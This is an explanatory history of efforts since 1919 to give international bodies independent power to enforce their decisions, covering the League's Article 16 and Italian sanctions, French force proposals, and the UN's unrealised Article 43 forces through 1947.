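# Attempts to give international bodies independent enforcement power, and why they failed

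## What it means for an international body to enforce its own decisions

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty to handle a shared matter, with a permanent staff, a budget and regular meetings. The encyclopedia article *International organization* reports that their number rose from about 60 in 1940 to about 350 in 1980 and has stayed roughly level since. These bodies allocate radio frequencies, track epidemics, lend money to governments in trouble and inspect nuclear reactors. Almost none of them can compel a powerful member to do something it has decided against.

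Since the peace settlement of 1919, governments and private campaigners have repeatedly proposed international bodies that could punish a state for breaking the rules. Governments have nearly always drawn back, sometimes from plans they had written themselves. The plans aimed at independent enforcement power, meaning the ability of an international body to decide on a penalty and carry it out with its own means, without the consent of the state it punishes or of that state's protectors. Protectors matter here because a small state can seldom stop a penalty alone but may have a powerful ally that can.

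### Sovereignty, consent and self-help

Sovereignty is a state's final legal authority over its own territory and people. A rule therefore binds a state mainly because the state has consented to it, usually by joining a treaty, and no police force enforces it. A government that thinks another has cheated it judges the case itself and responds with whatever means it has, from a protest or a trade embargo to war. This practice, called self-help, benefits strong states far more than weak ones.

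Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, also rests the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. It bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but makes an exception for enforcement measures. In Article 25, members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. By joining, states therefore accept, at least on paper, that the Council may act against them without asking for their consent again, and that they can be bound by decisions they opposed or had no vote on. These two articles do not settle who can still block a particular penalty.

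The Charter also still allows states a good deal of self-help. Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself against armed attack, alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, so the right continues if the Council never takes them. Judgments of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, also lack guaranteed enforcement. Members promise to obey the Court, but if the loser refuses, the winner can take the matter to the Security Council under Article 94, and the Council may act "if it deems necessary".

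### Collective security, the veto and Chapter VII

The Charter's alternative to self-help is collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. An ordinary alliance has an outside enemy, which its members can usually name. Under collective security the attacker is a fellow member, and may be a neighbour, a trading partner or the strongest member of all. The promise also obliges states to make sacrifices in quarrels that may not affect them. States are reluctant to do this, and the same reluctance appears in arms control. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's.

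The Security Council is responsible for organising a common response. It has five permanent members (China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States, and Russia, which holds the seat the Charter still assigns to the Soviet Union) and ten members elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. Elected members have no veto, but any seven of them can block a decision by withholding their votes.

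Chapter VII of the Charter, Articles 39 to 51, lets the Council order sanctions and authorise force. The Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists; the UN's own guide to Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, places this step before any enforcement measure. The Council may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. If it considers those inadequate, it may act by air, sea or land. The Council can use these powers in response to a broken treaty only if it is persuaded that the breach endangers peace, and the veto applies to that vote and all later ones.

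Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member that starts a war can therefore veto a finding that it did so, as well as any action against it. It can also block its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, because both require the Council's recommendation.

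### Five steps of enforcement

Enforcement is really several jobs, which different people can do and different people can block:

1. Observe conduct, through inspectors, instruments or satellite images.
2. Find a breach, meaning a formal judgment that the conduct breaks a rule.
3. Choose a penalty.
4. Carry it out, by stopping trade, seizing goods or sending troops.
5. Pay for the work.

An international body is independent at a step of enforcement only if no state can stop it there. States can stop it by vote, but also by turning inspectors away at the airport, keeping their troops at home or withholding their dues. Since each step depends on the one before, a body that is free to observe, judge and sentence still cannot punish anyone if a state stops it from carrying out the sentence.

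Debate about arms control has focused on observing and detecting violations, perhaps because these look like technical problems. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Charles Iklé (1960) thought this missed the most important point, that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In an article the next year, quoted by Roberts, Iklé added that a government may go ahead if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He also distinguished military measures that restore the position before the treaty from those that leave the violator worse off. A violator that risks only restoration can gain from an undetected breach and loses nothing if inspectors catch it.

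A body can be much more independent at some of the five steps than at others. The table below compares the Security Council with two other bodies. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Statute dates from 1956. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The other, in the last column, is an international authority to control atomic energy that was never created. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed it in June 1946 in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) recommended a version of it that December.

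| Step | Security Council | IAEA | Atomic authority proposed in 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe conduct | Inquiries it votes to open | Inspectors, where agreements admit them | Inspectors with unimpeded access |
| Find a breach | Vote, subject to veto | Board majority, no veto | Swift legal process, no veto |
| Choose a penalty | Vote, subject to veto | Loss of aid and membership rights | Penalties fixed in the treaty |
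| Carry it out | Members' sanctions and troops | Members' cooperation | States, by unstated means |
| Pay for it | Members' dues and contributors' own money | Members' dues | Open question |

The IAEA has the most freedom in deciding whether a state has broken its obligations. Its 35-country Board of Governors makes that finding by simple majority. The penalties the agency can impose itself are mild, and closer to Iklé's idea of restoration than to punishment. The Board can curtail aid and call for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties have little effect on a state that never needed the aid. The Board reports to the Security Council for anything heavier.

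The 1946 authority would have gone further than either existing body. The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the treaty itself to set the penalties, so that no later vote could soften them, and it wanted no legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", to protect a wilful violator. But its recommendations named no force to impose the penalties, and for the gravest violations they pointed to the right of self-defence in Article 51. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), an American study that preceded Baruch's speech, said that the authority could not hold its plants by force against the country around them, and that a UN guard could be "little more than a token". It relied instead on spreading the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants on theirs. Even this plan therefore ultimately relied on states to protect themselves.

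A body that depends on states for the last steps of enforcement can still be useful, because its findings give governments grounds to act, and sometimes they do. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Gallucci was not a neutral judge of those talks. Even if he was right, the case shows only that pressure can work when strong states care enough to apply it, and independent enforcement power would remove that condition.

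### A force of its own and a force lent by states

An international body has its own force when it recruits, pays and commands the force's members itself, so that no government can call them home. The UN has never had such an army. Governments supply its soldiers on terms that vary widely.

Article 43 of the UN Charter called for states to sign special agreements, treaties that would make named forces available to the Security Council before any crisis arose. No state has ever concluded one (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*). Peacekeeping missions instead rely on voluntary contributions, which the UN negotiates for each mission. These missions generally have the consent of the states concerned and do not take the offensive. When the Council wants to force a state to comply, it authorises a coalition of willing members to fight. Levin counts three such operations,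 in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. The participating states or their regional organisations command the coalition's troops, and the Council generally does not choose who takes part. Its 2011 resolution on Libya, for example, authorised whichever members had notified the Secretary-General.

An international body's independence depends on the terms under which governments supply its troops. A government asked to contribute to a single mission can decline, attach conditions or leave early. Troops promised under Article 43 of the UN Charter would have been harder to withhold because governments would have committed them by treaty. They would still have served in national units, however, and Article 44 gives a contributing state outside the Security Council a part in decisions about using its own contingents. A refusal matters much more when the refusing state owns most of the transport aircraft than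 when other states will contribute in its place.

The Security Council also depends on national governments to enforce sanctions, though this is less obvious. It has no customs officers or banks, so when it orders an embargo under Article 41, governments have to stop the ships and freeze the accounts. A neighbour of the sanctioned country that ignores violations can undo much of the effect.

The UN also depends on its members for money. The General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among them, and under Article 19 a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions normally loses its vote in the Assembly. The article does not affect votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member can stop paying and keep its veto. A coalition that funds its own operations avoids disputes over dues, but the Council then has even less say over those operations.

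### Three kinds of failure

Attempts to supply these missing powers have failed at different moments, and it is a mistake to treat the failures as one.

The atomic authority is the clearest case of a plan that never won agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's documentary record, the Security Council voted nine to two on 22 June 1948 for a resolution on the atomic commission's reports, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. No state ever took on the duties in the plan, so none broke them, and we can only guess whether the authority would have worked. The evidence consists largely of what governments said while bargaining, which may not reflect their actual motives.

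Governments agreed to other plans but never carried them out. Every UN member accepts Article 43 by joining, and Levin provisionally concludes that the article is still legally in force, but no member has kept the promise it contains. A government can easily endorse the principle of a common force. Agreement is harder when governments must decide how many battalions the force needs, which countries will supply them, and who will command them.

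In other cases the enforcement machinery exists, with a staff and a budget, but a state blocks its use. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026) that the three opponents were Russia, China and Niger. Russia and China each had one vote on the Board and lost, but either can veto a new penalty in the Security Council. Such blocking is selective, since the Council did authorise force over Korea, Kuwait and Libya. This kind of failure is therefore the most informative to study, because one can compare the cases that went through with those that did not and ask what differed.

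A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Abolishing the veto would not by itself have created an Article 43 force, because each state would still have had to ratify its own agreement. Better inspectors would not stop a government from accepting their finding but blocking the penalty. The failures also compound. Because states never supplied the forces they promised in 1945, the Council has to look for willing contributors in every crisis, and each state can refuse.

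## The League of Nations and proposals for an international army, 1919–1939

France made the first serious attempt to give an international body its own soldiers in 1919, at the Paris peace conference that founded the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League had an Assembly of all its members, a smaller Council on which the great powers held permanent seats, and a secretariat in Geneva. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, chaired the commission that drafted the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, between February and April.

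### Bourgeois's proposal and the refusal

Léon Bourgeois, a former prime minister, argued the French case on the commission. *Proposed International Force*, a Reuter dispatch of 11 February 1919, reported that he wanted an international military force stationed in France, as the strategic centre of Europe. According to the Evening Post's *International Army* (1919), he reasoned that Britain and the United States could easily think such an army unnecessary because they were protected by the Channel and an ocean, but France had an open land frontier and needed "something more than a beautiful experiment". The newspaper added that the British and Americans were understood to have come round to the French view, but this proved wrong.

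The librarian Florence Wilson traced the idea through the commission's minutes in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*. One French amendment would have put members' troops and armaments under international control and provided for a permanent international force. A milder one would have created only a permanent organisation, in effect a general staff, to plan military and naval measures and make them "immediately operative" in an emergency. The conference rejected both. Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate, offered a concession that became Article 9, which set up a permanent commission to advise the Council on military questions. The commission could not act on its own initiative, and the French pressed for more until the final session on 28 April. In *The Outline of History*, H. G. Wells called Bourgeois long-winded but thought he explained the need for such powers clearly.

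President Wilson objected partly on legal grounds, telling the commission that the American Constitution did not let him accept outside control of the country's forces. He also thought that an international army would look like replacing national militarism with international militarism, and he asked France to trust that the other countries would come to its aid when danger arose. During a discussion of voting rights on the Council, Cecil said that the League should not be able to command a state's soldiers without that state's consent.

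Britain and the United States were just as unwilling to let a majority bind them. When Belgium, France, Serbia and Greece tried to strengthen the Council's rulings on disputes, the Greek delegate suggested making these rulings binding if four of the five great powers and three of the four smaller members agreed. Both governments opposed this. The final text left members free to act as they saw fit whenever the Council, excluding the parties to the dispute, was not unanimous. Bourgeois complained that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared and that states would have to make separate alliances.

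In 1919 the French government was seeking an alliance with Britain and the United States. Jackson's *A Tran-Atlantic Condominium of Democratic Power* describes how the two countries offered that March to defend France against German attack until the League could provide security itself. In return, the French premier, Georges Clemenceau, gave up his demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany. His adviser André Tardieu had seen a chance to draw the Americans into an alliance "under the cover of the League of Nations". The US Senate then failed to ratify the American guarantee, Britain dropped its own, and France had neither an alliance nor a League army.

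Tardieu's phrase raises doubt about whose army Bourgeois's force would have been. Germany was not admitted to the League until 1926, and a force based in France would have stood on the border of the state it was most likely to fight. Maiolo and Robson, in *The League of Nations* (2025), go further and argue that the League's overriding purpose was to preserve the victors' dominance, by force where necessary. The proposal for a French-based army fits that reading well, but the refusal of the two strongest victors to create one is harder to reconcile with it.

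### What Article 16 required

The League had no army and instead had Article 16 of the Covenant (reproduced with its later amendments in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*). The article applied only when a member went to war in breach of Articles 12, 13 or 15, which required members to submit serious disputes to arbitration or to the Council and to wait three months after the decision before fighting. Some wars therefore remained lawful. France wanted Article 16 to cover violations of the Covenant's arms limits as well, but Britain opposed this.

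On paper, the economic penalty applied automatically to any member that went to war illegally. The violator was "ipso facto" deemed to have committed an act of war against every other member. The others agreed to cut off all trade and finance immediately, to forbid dealings between their nationals and the violator's, and to prevent the violator's nationals from dealing with anyone else, even in countries outside the League. The French had persuaded the drafters to delete the words "so far as possible".

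The Council had a duty to recommend what forces each government should contribute to military action, but it had to agree unanimously, and no government had to follow the recommendation. Members also promised to share the economic losses and to let cooperating troops cross their territory. As a last resort, the League could expel the violator.

Article 16 did not name anyone to decide whether a breach had occurred. In October 1921 the Assembly adopted resolutions to guide members, which said that each member had to decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant. Under these resolutions, an illegal war entitled the other members to go to war with the violator but did not automatically put them at war, and they could apply economic pressure in stages. Amendments adopted at the same time would have had the Council give an opinion on the breach, without counting the parties' votes,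 and recommend a date for sanctions to begin. The Council could also have allowed particular members to delay sanctions. Too few states ratified these amendments for them to take effect.

The resolutions made it easy for a reluctant government to find that no breach had occurred, and they are often described as the moment when Article 16 lost its force. But they also meant that a violator's friends on the Council could not stop other members from acting, which proved important in 1935.

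Japan's seizure of Manchuria, which began in September 1931, showed that League members could agree on a judgement and still not enforce it. The Assembly adopted a report against Japan in February 1933. Only Japan voted no, and under the Covenant the vote of a party to the dispute did not count. Members then agreed not to recognise the regime Japan had set up, but they imposed no sanctions. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

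### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

The Assembly had tried to close these gaps in October 1924 with the Geneva Protocol, a treaty that would have made the peaceful settlement of disputes compulsory. A state that went to war after refusing arbitration, or in defiance of a ruling, would be presumed the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. A single dissenting vote, which had been enough to protect a violator, would instead have kept the penalty in place. If the facts were unclear, the Council could impose an armistice by a two-thirds vote and treat any state that refused it as the aggressor.

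The Council would then have called on members to apply sanctions, and they would have been obliged to comply. The Protocol still let each member consider its geography and armaments when deciding how much to contribute. It also allowed governments to tell the Council in advance which forces they could send at once, but did not require them to offer any.

Britain's Labour government had helped to launch the Protocol but lost office within weeks. Its Conservative successor rejected the treaty, and the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, explained why to the Council in March 1925. The Covenant's drafters had assumed that nearly every major state would belong to the League, but the United States had not joined. The Royal Navy would mainly be responsible for enforcing a blockade and might have to stop American ships. The self-governing Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, did not want to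 be drawn into European wars or to have outsiders rule on their immigration laws. Chamberlain also disliked the Protocol's emphasis on penalties, which he thought would turn the League from conciliation towards organising war.

Only Czechoslovakia ratified the Protocol. Later in 1925 Britain accepted a narrower commitment in the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. With its worldwide trade and large navy, Britain had good reason to prefer this to guaranteeing every frontier.

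### Bombers for the League

France returned to the idea of a League force on 5 February 1932, at the opening of the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva. Tardieu, by then war minister, wrote the new plan. The proposals of the French Delegation (1932) treated disarmament as part of general policy, which in practice meant that France would reduce its weapons only in exchange for security.

Under the plan, only the League would have the largest bombers. States could keep battleships, heavy artillery and large submarines if they promised to make them available to the League when it acted against an aggressor. National contingents would form an international force, part of which would be ready to occupy a threatened area before fighting began. A wire report headed *Armed Disarmament* described the plan as a complete surprise and highlighted its "world fleet of large bombing 'planes".

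Tardieu's plan covered civil aviation because airliners could be converted into bombers. Countries that gave up their bombers but kept large passenger fleets might rearm in days, so he proposed to limit the size of national aircraft and put larger ones under international control. In Britain, the Liberal politician David Davies and his New Commonwealth Society campaigned from 1932 for an international police force with a strong air arm. Aircraft appealed to such campaigners because a small force could reach a distant aggressor without marching across other countries. The force would have needed bases in some country and crews willing to bomb their own countries if ordered.

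A second French plan, the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932), followed in November. It kept the specialised contingents and the international air force, but asked more of the European states than of Britain and the United States. In a speech reprinted in *Defining International Aggression*, the Soviet delegation complained that any cuts in the French proposals depended on the conference accepting the whole French scheme.

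In Britain, The Spectator (1932) objected that the February plan implied an armed super-state, contrary to the intention of the Covenant. It doubted that even France would accept the loss of sovereignty involved. This doubt was partly justified. Louis Aubert, who helped to devise the plan and had worked for Tardieu in 1919, privately called its central idea, common action against aggressors, "unreal" except "as a tactic" for winning over public opinion (Davies, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, 2004).

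Nobody tested whether France was bluffing, and according to Davies, the British government ignored the plan, having decided in December 1931 to give no security guarantees in Europe beyond Locarno. Davies argues that France later made more concessions than any other great power. Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb from the air for "police" purposes, by which it meant controlling its empire. Germany left the conference for good in October 1933, and the conference adjourned in June 1934 without a treaty.

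### Sanctions on Italy, 1935–36

Italy, a great power, invaded its fellow League member Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, the Council's other members found that Italy had gone to war in breach of Article 12. Within about a week of the invasion, fifty governments in the Assembly had accepted that finding, and only Austria, Hungary and Albania had sided with Italy. Italy could not veto the finding because, under the resolutions of 1921, each government gave its own judgment.

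A committee of members then chose the penalties, most of which took effect on 18 November:

- Members stopped selling arms to Italy, and lifted their restrictions on arms for Ethiopia.
- They refused loans and credit to the Italian government and Italian businesses.
- They stopped importing nearly all Italian goods.
- They stopped exporting certain war materials to Italy, including rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron, nickel and transport animals.

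This was much less than the complete break in relations that Article 16 required. The list omitted oil, coal and steel. The committee said it had chosen goods whose supply League members largely controlled, since an embargo on anything else would only shift the trade to non-members. The United States was the world's largest oil producer, and its 1921 peace treaty with Germany specified that it was not bound by any League action. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration asked American companies not to profit from the war, but it had no legal power to stop oil exports, and shipments to Italy rose.

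Besides the problem of supply, the League faced a threat from the Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini, who let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The British navy expected to do most of the fighting and doubted that France would help. France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini much of Ethiopia in return for peace. The press published the terms and Hoare had to resign, but the League had put off its decision on oil.

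League experts reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo could be effective in about three and a half months if every supplier joined and the United States held its exports to their earlier level. Britain supported an embargo on 2 March, but France asked for one more attempt at mediation. On 7 March German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither government then wanted a quarrel with Italy. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later wrote in his memoir that Mussolini had admitted that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark is second-hand, and a week seems far too short given the experts' estimate.

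Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, called continued sanctions "the very midsummer of madness", and the League ended them on 15 July. The sanctions had been meant to stop a conquest that was now complete. Members could have kept them as a punishment, but Britain and France hoped to win Italy back as a partner against Germany. Italy left the League anyway, giving notice in December 1937.

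### The force in the Saar

Italian soldiers had served under the League less than a year before Italy invaded Ethiopia. The League had administered the Saar, a German coal-mining region on the French border, since 1920, and its people were to vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany, join France or stay under the League. Nazi intimidation made violence likely. In December 1934 the Council sent about 3,300 troops under a British general: some 1,500 from Britain, 1,300 from Italy and about 250 each from Sweden and the Netherlands. The vote was peaceful. About 90 per cent chose Germany, which took over the territory on 1 March, and the troops went home.

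The Saar force shows that governments could assemble an international force within weeks and place it under one commander, but not that such a force could have stopped a determined state. France and Germany had both agreed to the force, and the League was already the lawful government of the territory. The troops had a short task with a fixed end, and Germany, the strongest interested party, expected to win the vote. In Ethiopia, a League force would have had to fight Italy, one of the main contributors to the Saar force.

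### What the drafters of 1944–45 concluded

The governments that planned the United Nations in 1944 and 1945 learned from the League that enforcement required forces committed in advance and agreement among the great powers. The UN Charter therefore provided for special agreements to commit forces and gave the great powers a veto.

The Italian case supports the second lesson better than the first. Britain had a large fleet in the Mediterranean in the autumn of 1935, and with French help it could have cut the sea route between Italy and its army in East Africa. But neither government wanted to use its ships against a country it might need, and forces pledged to the League would have come largely from the same two governments. A rule requiring the great powers to agree would at least have kept the League from starting a confrontation that they would not finish, but it would also have let Italy,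 as a permanent member of the Council, veto the sanctions.

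## The United Nations forces promised in Article 43, 1943–1948

In the Moscow Declaration of 30 October 1943, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China promised to found an organisation to keep the peace. Their officials drafted its outline between August and October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington.

All four governments wanted the organisation to have forces on call. The Soviet delegation proposed an international air corps, which would have given the organisation its own aircraft. The Americans and British preferred national squadrons that governments would hold ready for joint action, and the Soviet delegates eventually accepted this. After that, the plan relied entirely on forces lent by states.

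### The bargain on the veto

None of the four powers meant to let the others order it into a war, but at Dumbarton Oaks they could not agree on whether a power should vote when it was a party to the dispute. The Soviet Union insisted that it should. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin accepted Roosevelt's compromise, now in Article 27 of the Charter, under which a power that was party to a dispute could veto only enforcement.

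The veto and the promise of forces depended on each other. A great power that pledged troops without a veto would have given other governments the right to send its soldiers into battle. The sponsoring powers made this argument on 7 June 1945 at the San Francisco conference, where fifty governments completed the Charter. They said they could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had not supported. In return for accepting the veto, smaller states could call on the world's strongest armies, but only against attackers that no permanent member wanted to protect.

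Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led an attempt to remove the veto from peaceful settlement, which failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy to make the point. Most of the veto's critics were prepared to keep it for enforcement. Canada won one concession for states outside the Council, which became Article 44.

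### From special agreement to command

Articles 42 to 47 of the Charter set out a sequence that was meant to take a soldier from a national barracks to a UN operation:

1. The Security Council negotiates a special agreement with a member or group of members. It covers the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the facilities the state will provide, including rights of passage. The state then ratifies it under its own constitution (Article 43).
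2. Members keep some air force units ready for immediate use, within the limits of their agreements (Article 45).
3. When a crisis comes, the Council decides to use force (Article 42).
4. Before calling for troops from a state outside the Council, it invites that state to join the decisions about using them (Article 44).
5. The Council plans the operation with the help of the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives (Articles 46 and 47).
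6. The committee directs the strategy under the Council's authority. Article 47 left questions of command for later.

A permanent member could block this process before any crisis arose, because concluding a special agreement is a substantive decision of the Council. Article 43 also set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible" and no minimum contribution, so a state could stay out by not agreeing to terms.

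Until enough Article 43 agreements were in force, Article 106 required the four signatories of the Moscow Declaration and France to consult one another, and other members when necessary, about joint action on the UN's behalf. The five powers could therefore act together without the promised forces, but only when they agreed.

### What Congress reserved

The Senate had kept the United States out of the League partly because senators feared that foreigners would decide when Americans fought. In July 1945, while the Senate was debating the Charter, President Harry Truman promised to ask Congress to approve any special agreement. The UN Participation Act, which he signed on 20 December 1945, made that approval a legal requirement.

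Section 6 of the Act authorised the president to negotiate special agreements but required both houses of Congress to approve each one, through an act or joint resolution. After Congress approved an agreement, the president could supply the forces it listed whenever the Council called for them under Article 42, without asking Congress again. The Act did not authorise him to supply anything beyond the list.

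Congress thus agreed to give up a vote on each operation in exchange for a vote on the size of the pledge. Every operation would still have needed American consent, since the president's delegate could veto it. But the decision would have moved from Congress to the White House, and senators had reason to look closely at any agreement that reached them. No agreement ever reached them, and Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without one and without a vote of Congress.

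### The report of 30 April 1947

On 16 February 1946, the Security Council gave the Military Staff Committee its first task, to study Article 43 from a military point of view. The officers decided to start with general principles and were still arguing when the General Assembly called for faster progress that December. In February 1947 the Council gave them until 30 April, and the committee met the deadline with a report of 41 articles. *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook, reprints the report in full along with each delegation's reasons.

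Historians usually say the five powers agreed on 25 of the 41 articles, and a count of the text confirms it. The other 16 include two, on the overall strength of the force, that the Soviet delegation accepted on condition that the other powers accept its position on other points.

Under the agreed articles, the force would have had little independence even if the rest had been settled. It would have consisted of ordinary national units, most of them supplied at first by the permanent members. The committee ruled out pressing any state to enlarge its army for the purpose, and smaller members that could not spare troops could offer facilities instead. The Council would have controlled the force during an operation, but each contingent would have kept its own commander and military law. These commanders could also communicate directly with their governments "on all matters", so a commander who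 objected to an order could have asked his government for instructions.

#### Equal or comparable contributions

The most damaging dispute was over what each of the five permanent members should contribute. The Soviet delegation wanted each to provide the same number of land, sea and air forces. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions of roughly similar total value, so that one power might supply mostly ships and another mostly infantry.

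The Soviet Union's delegate, Andrei Gromyko, defended equal contributions at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947) on 6 June. He argued that the five powers had equal rights and responsibilities under the Charter, so none should have a privileged position in the force. If some states supplied most of the aircraft or ships, they would dominate the force and might use it for their own purposes. In response to the complaint that weaker powers could not match the stronger ones, he said that the Council needed only a small force now that Germany and Japan had been defeated, and that a power that still had difficulty could ask the Council for an exception.

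The American officers replied that identical contributions would limit every part of the force to what the weakest contributor could provide. If one permanent member had no aircraft carriers to give, the force would have none. They expected exceptions to equality to become the norm. The British wanted equality of sacrifice, which identical contributions would not produce among countries with such different armed forces. The French called identical contributions utopian, and the Chinese thought they were a fine ideal but would leave the UN with a feeble police force.

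Each side stood to gain from the principle it defended. The United States had by far the largest navy and long-range air force, while the Soviet Union's strength was its army. Each exception that Gromyko described as flexible would have needed a Council decision. The Soviet Union could veto that decision, and so could have decided how much American air power entered the force.

#### Bases and rights of passage

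The American, British and Chinese delegations wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee that UN forces could cross a member's territory and use its available bases, with the details left to later agreements. The British doubted that a force without assured bases could act effectively. The French also wanted bases, but thought each agreement should list them. They argued that a state needed to know which airfields to maintain, and that negotiating over bases during a crisis would help an aggressor.

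The Soviet delegation pointed out that Article 43 mentions facilities and rights of passage but not bases. The Americans answered that bases were the most important facility. Gromyko made a deeper political objection, telling the Council that bases inevitably affected a nation's sovereignty and that the agreements would let some members lawfully keep troops in other members' countries indefinitely. The other four proposed an article saying that a state would keep sovereignty and command over any base it offered. The Soviet delegation rejected that too, because it did not want the report to deal with bases.

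#### Where the forces would wait

The delegations also disagreed about where the forces should be kept between operations. The American, British and Chinese delegations wanted to let each state keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to be, arguing that forces spread around the world could reach a crisis sooner. The Soviet Union wanted each contingent kept inside its own country's borders, with an exception for occupied enemy territory, and said that foreign garrisons made nations anxious about their independence.

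Molotov (1946), in *Armed Forces of the United Nations on Foreign Territory*, had already attacked the presence of American and British troops in friendly countries the previous November. The proposal would have affected Moscow little, since the exception covered its largest foreign garrisons, which were in former enemy states such as Germany and Hungary. Egypt had a similar worry about foreign troops. When Transjordan applied to join the UN in 1946, Egypt's delegate supported the application but questioned whether Transjordan's treaty allowing British troops to stay was consistent with the sovereign equality of members.

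France disliked both texts. It complained that the Soviet rule suited a country whose territory was all in one piece and did not account for the scattered French empire. It thought the phrase "legal right of access" was vague enough to cause suspicion, and proposed a list of permitted places.

#### When they would leave

The Soviet delegation wanted troops home between 30 and 90 days after finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise. Troops still in a country that had only lent them passage or facilities would have had up to 30 days more. This would have protected both the host and the contributor, since both would know when the troops had to go home. The other four delegations answered that no one could predict how long an operation's aftermath would last. They wanted troops to leave "as soon as possible", on dates set by the Council.

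The dispute over withdrawal dates mattered more because of the veto. Under the Soviet text, troops would have gone home unless all five permanent members were willing to let them stay. Under the other text, any permanent member, including the one whose troops were there, could have blocked a withdrawal date.

#### Supply and emergencies

All five agreed that each state should supply its own troops and keep reserves for them. They differed over what to do when a state could no longer do so, for instance after an enemy had overrun it. The Americans, British and Chinese wanted the Council to arrange help from other members, but only with the consent of any state whose contingent would lose equipment. France and the Soviet Union preferred a short clause allowing exceptions at the request of the state in difficulty. The Soviet delegation saw no need to discuss such cases in advance, arguing that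 the Council should never ask a state for more than it could provide. France did not want foreign soldiers filling gaps in a national contingent.

France and China also wanted the right to take back their pledged forces in a "national emergency", which they defined to include an armed attempt to overthrow the government. China was in a civil war, and France was fighting an independence movement in Indochina. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all rejected the proposal. The Americans objected that a state could then cancel its agreement on its own authority, and the British argued that nobody could define an emergency precisely enough to prevent abuse. But both added that a state which needed its troops in a real emergency could expect the Council to be understanding.

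The committee left two larger matters out of its report. French officers complained in an annex that the five members had not discussed who would pay for the force, or how the Council would identify an aggressor quickly enough for the force to be useful.

### How large a force

The five powers differed widely in their estimates of the strength the Council needed. The table below gives four of these estimates, each for the whole force rather than for that country's share.

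| | United States | France | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 20 | 16 | 8–12 | 12 |
| Aircraft | 3,800 | 1,275 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Battleships | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 18–24 | 24 | 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On land and in the air, the Soviet figures were close to the British ones. The American estimate was the outlier, with about three times as many aircraft as any other. A compromise on numbers alone looks possible. The figures for ships were harder to reconcile. A force without carriers would have depended on airfields ashore, and the Soviet Union also opposed any promise of bases. Under the Soviet positions, the force could have fought near its contributors' borders but would have struggled to reach a distant war, while under the American estimate it could have fought almost anywhere, largely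 with the kinds of weapons in which the United States led.

### The Council debates and the committee stops

The Security Council took up the report at its *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1947) on 4 June. The United States had asked for an early discussion, and its delegate, Herschel Johnson, assured a puzzled Gromyko that the request had no hidden purpose.

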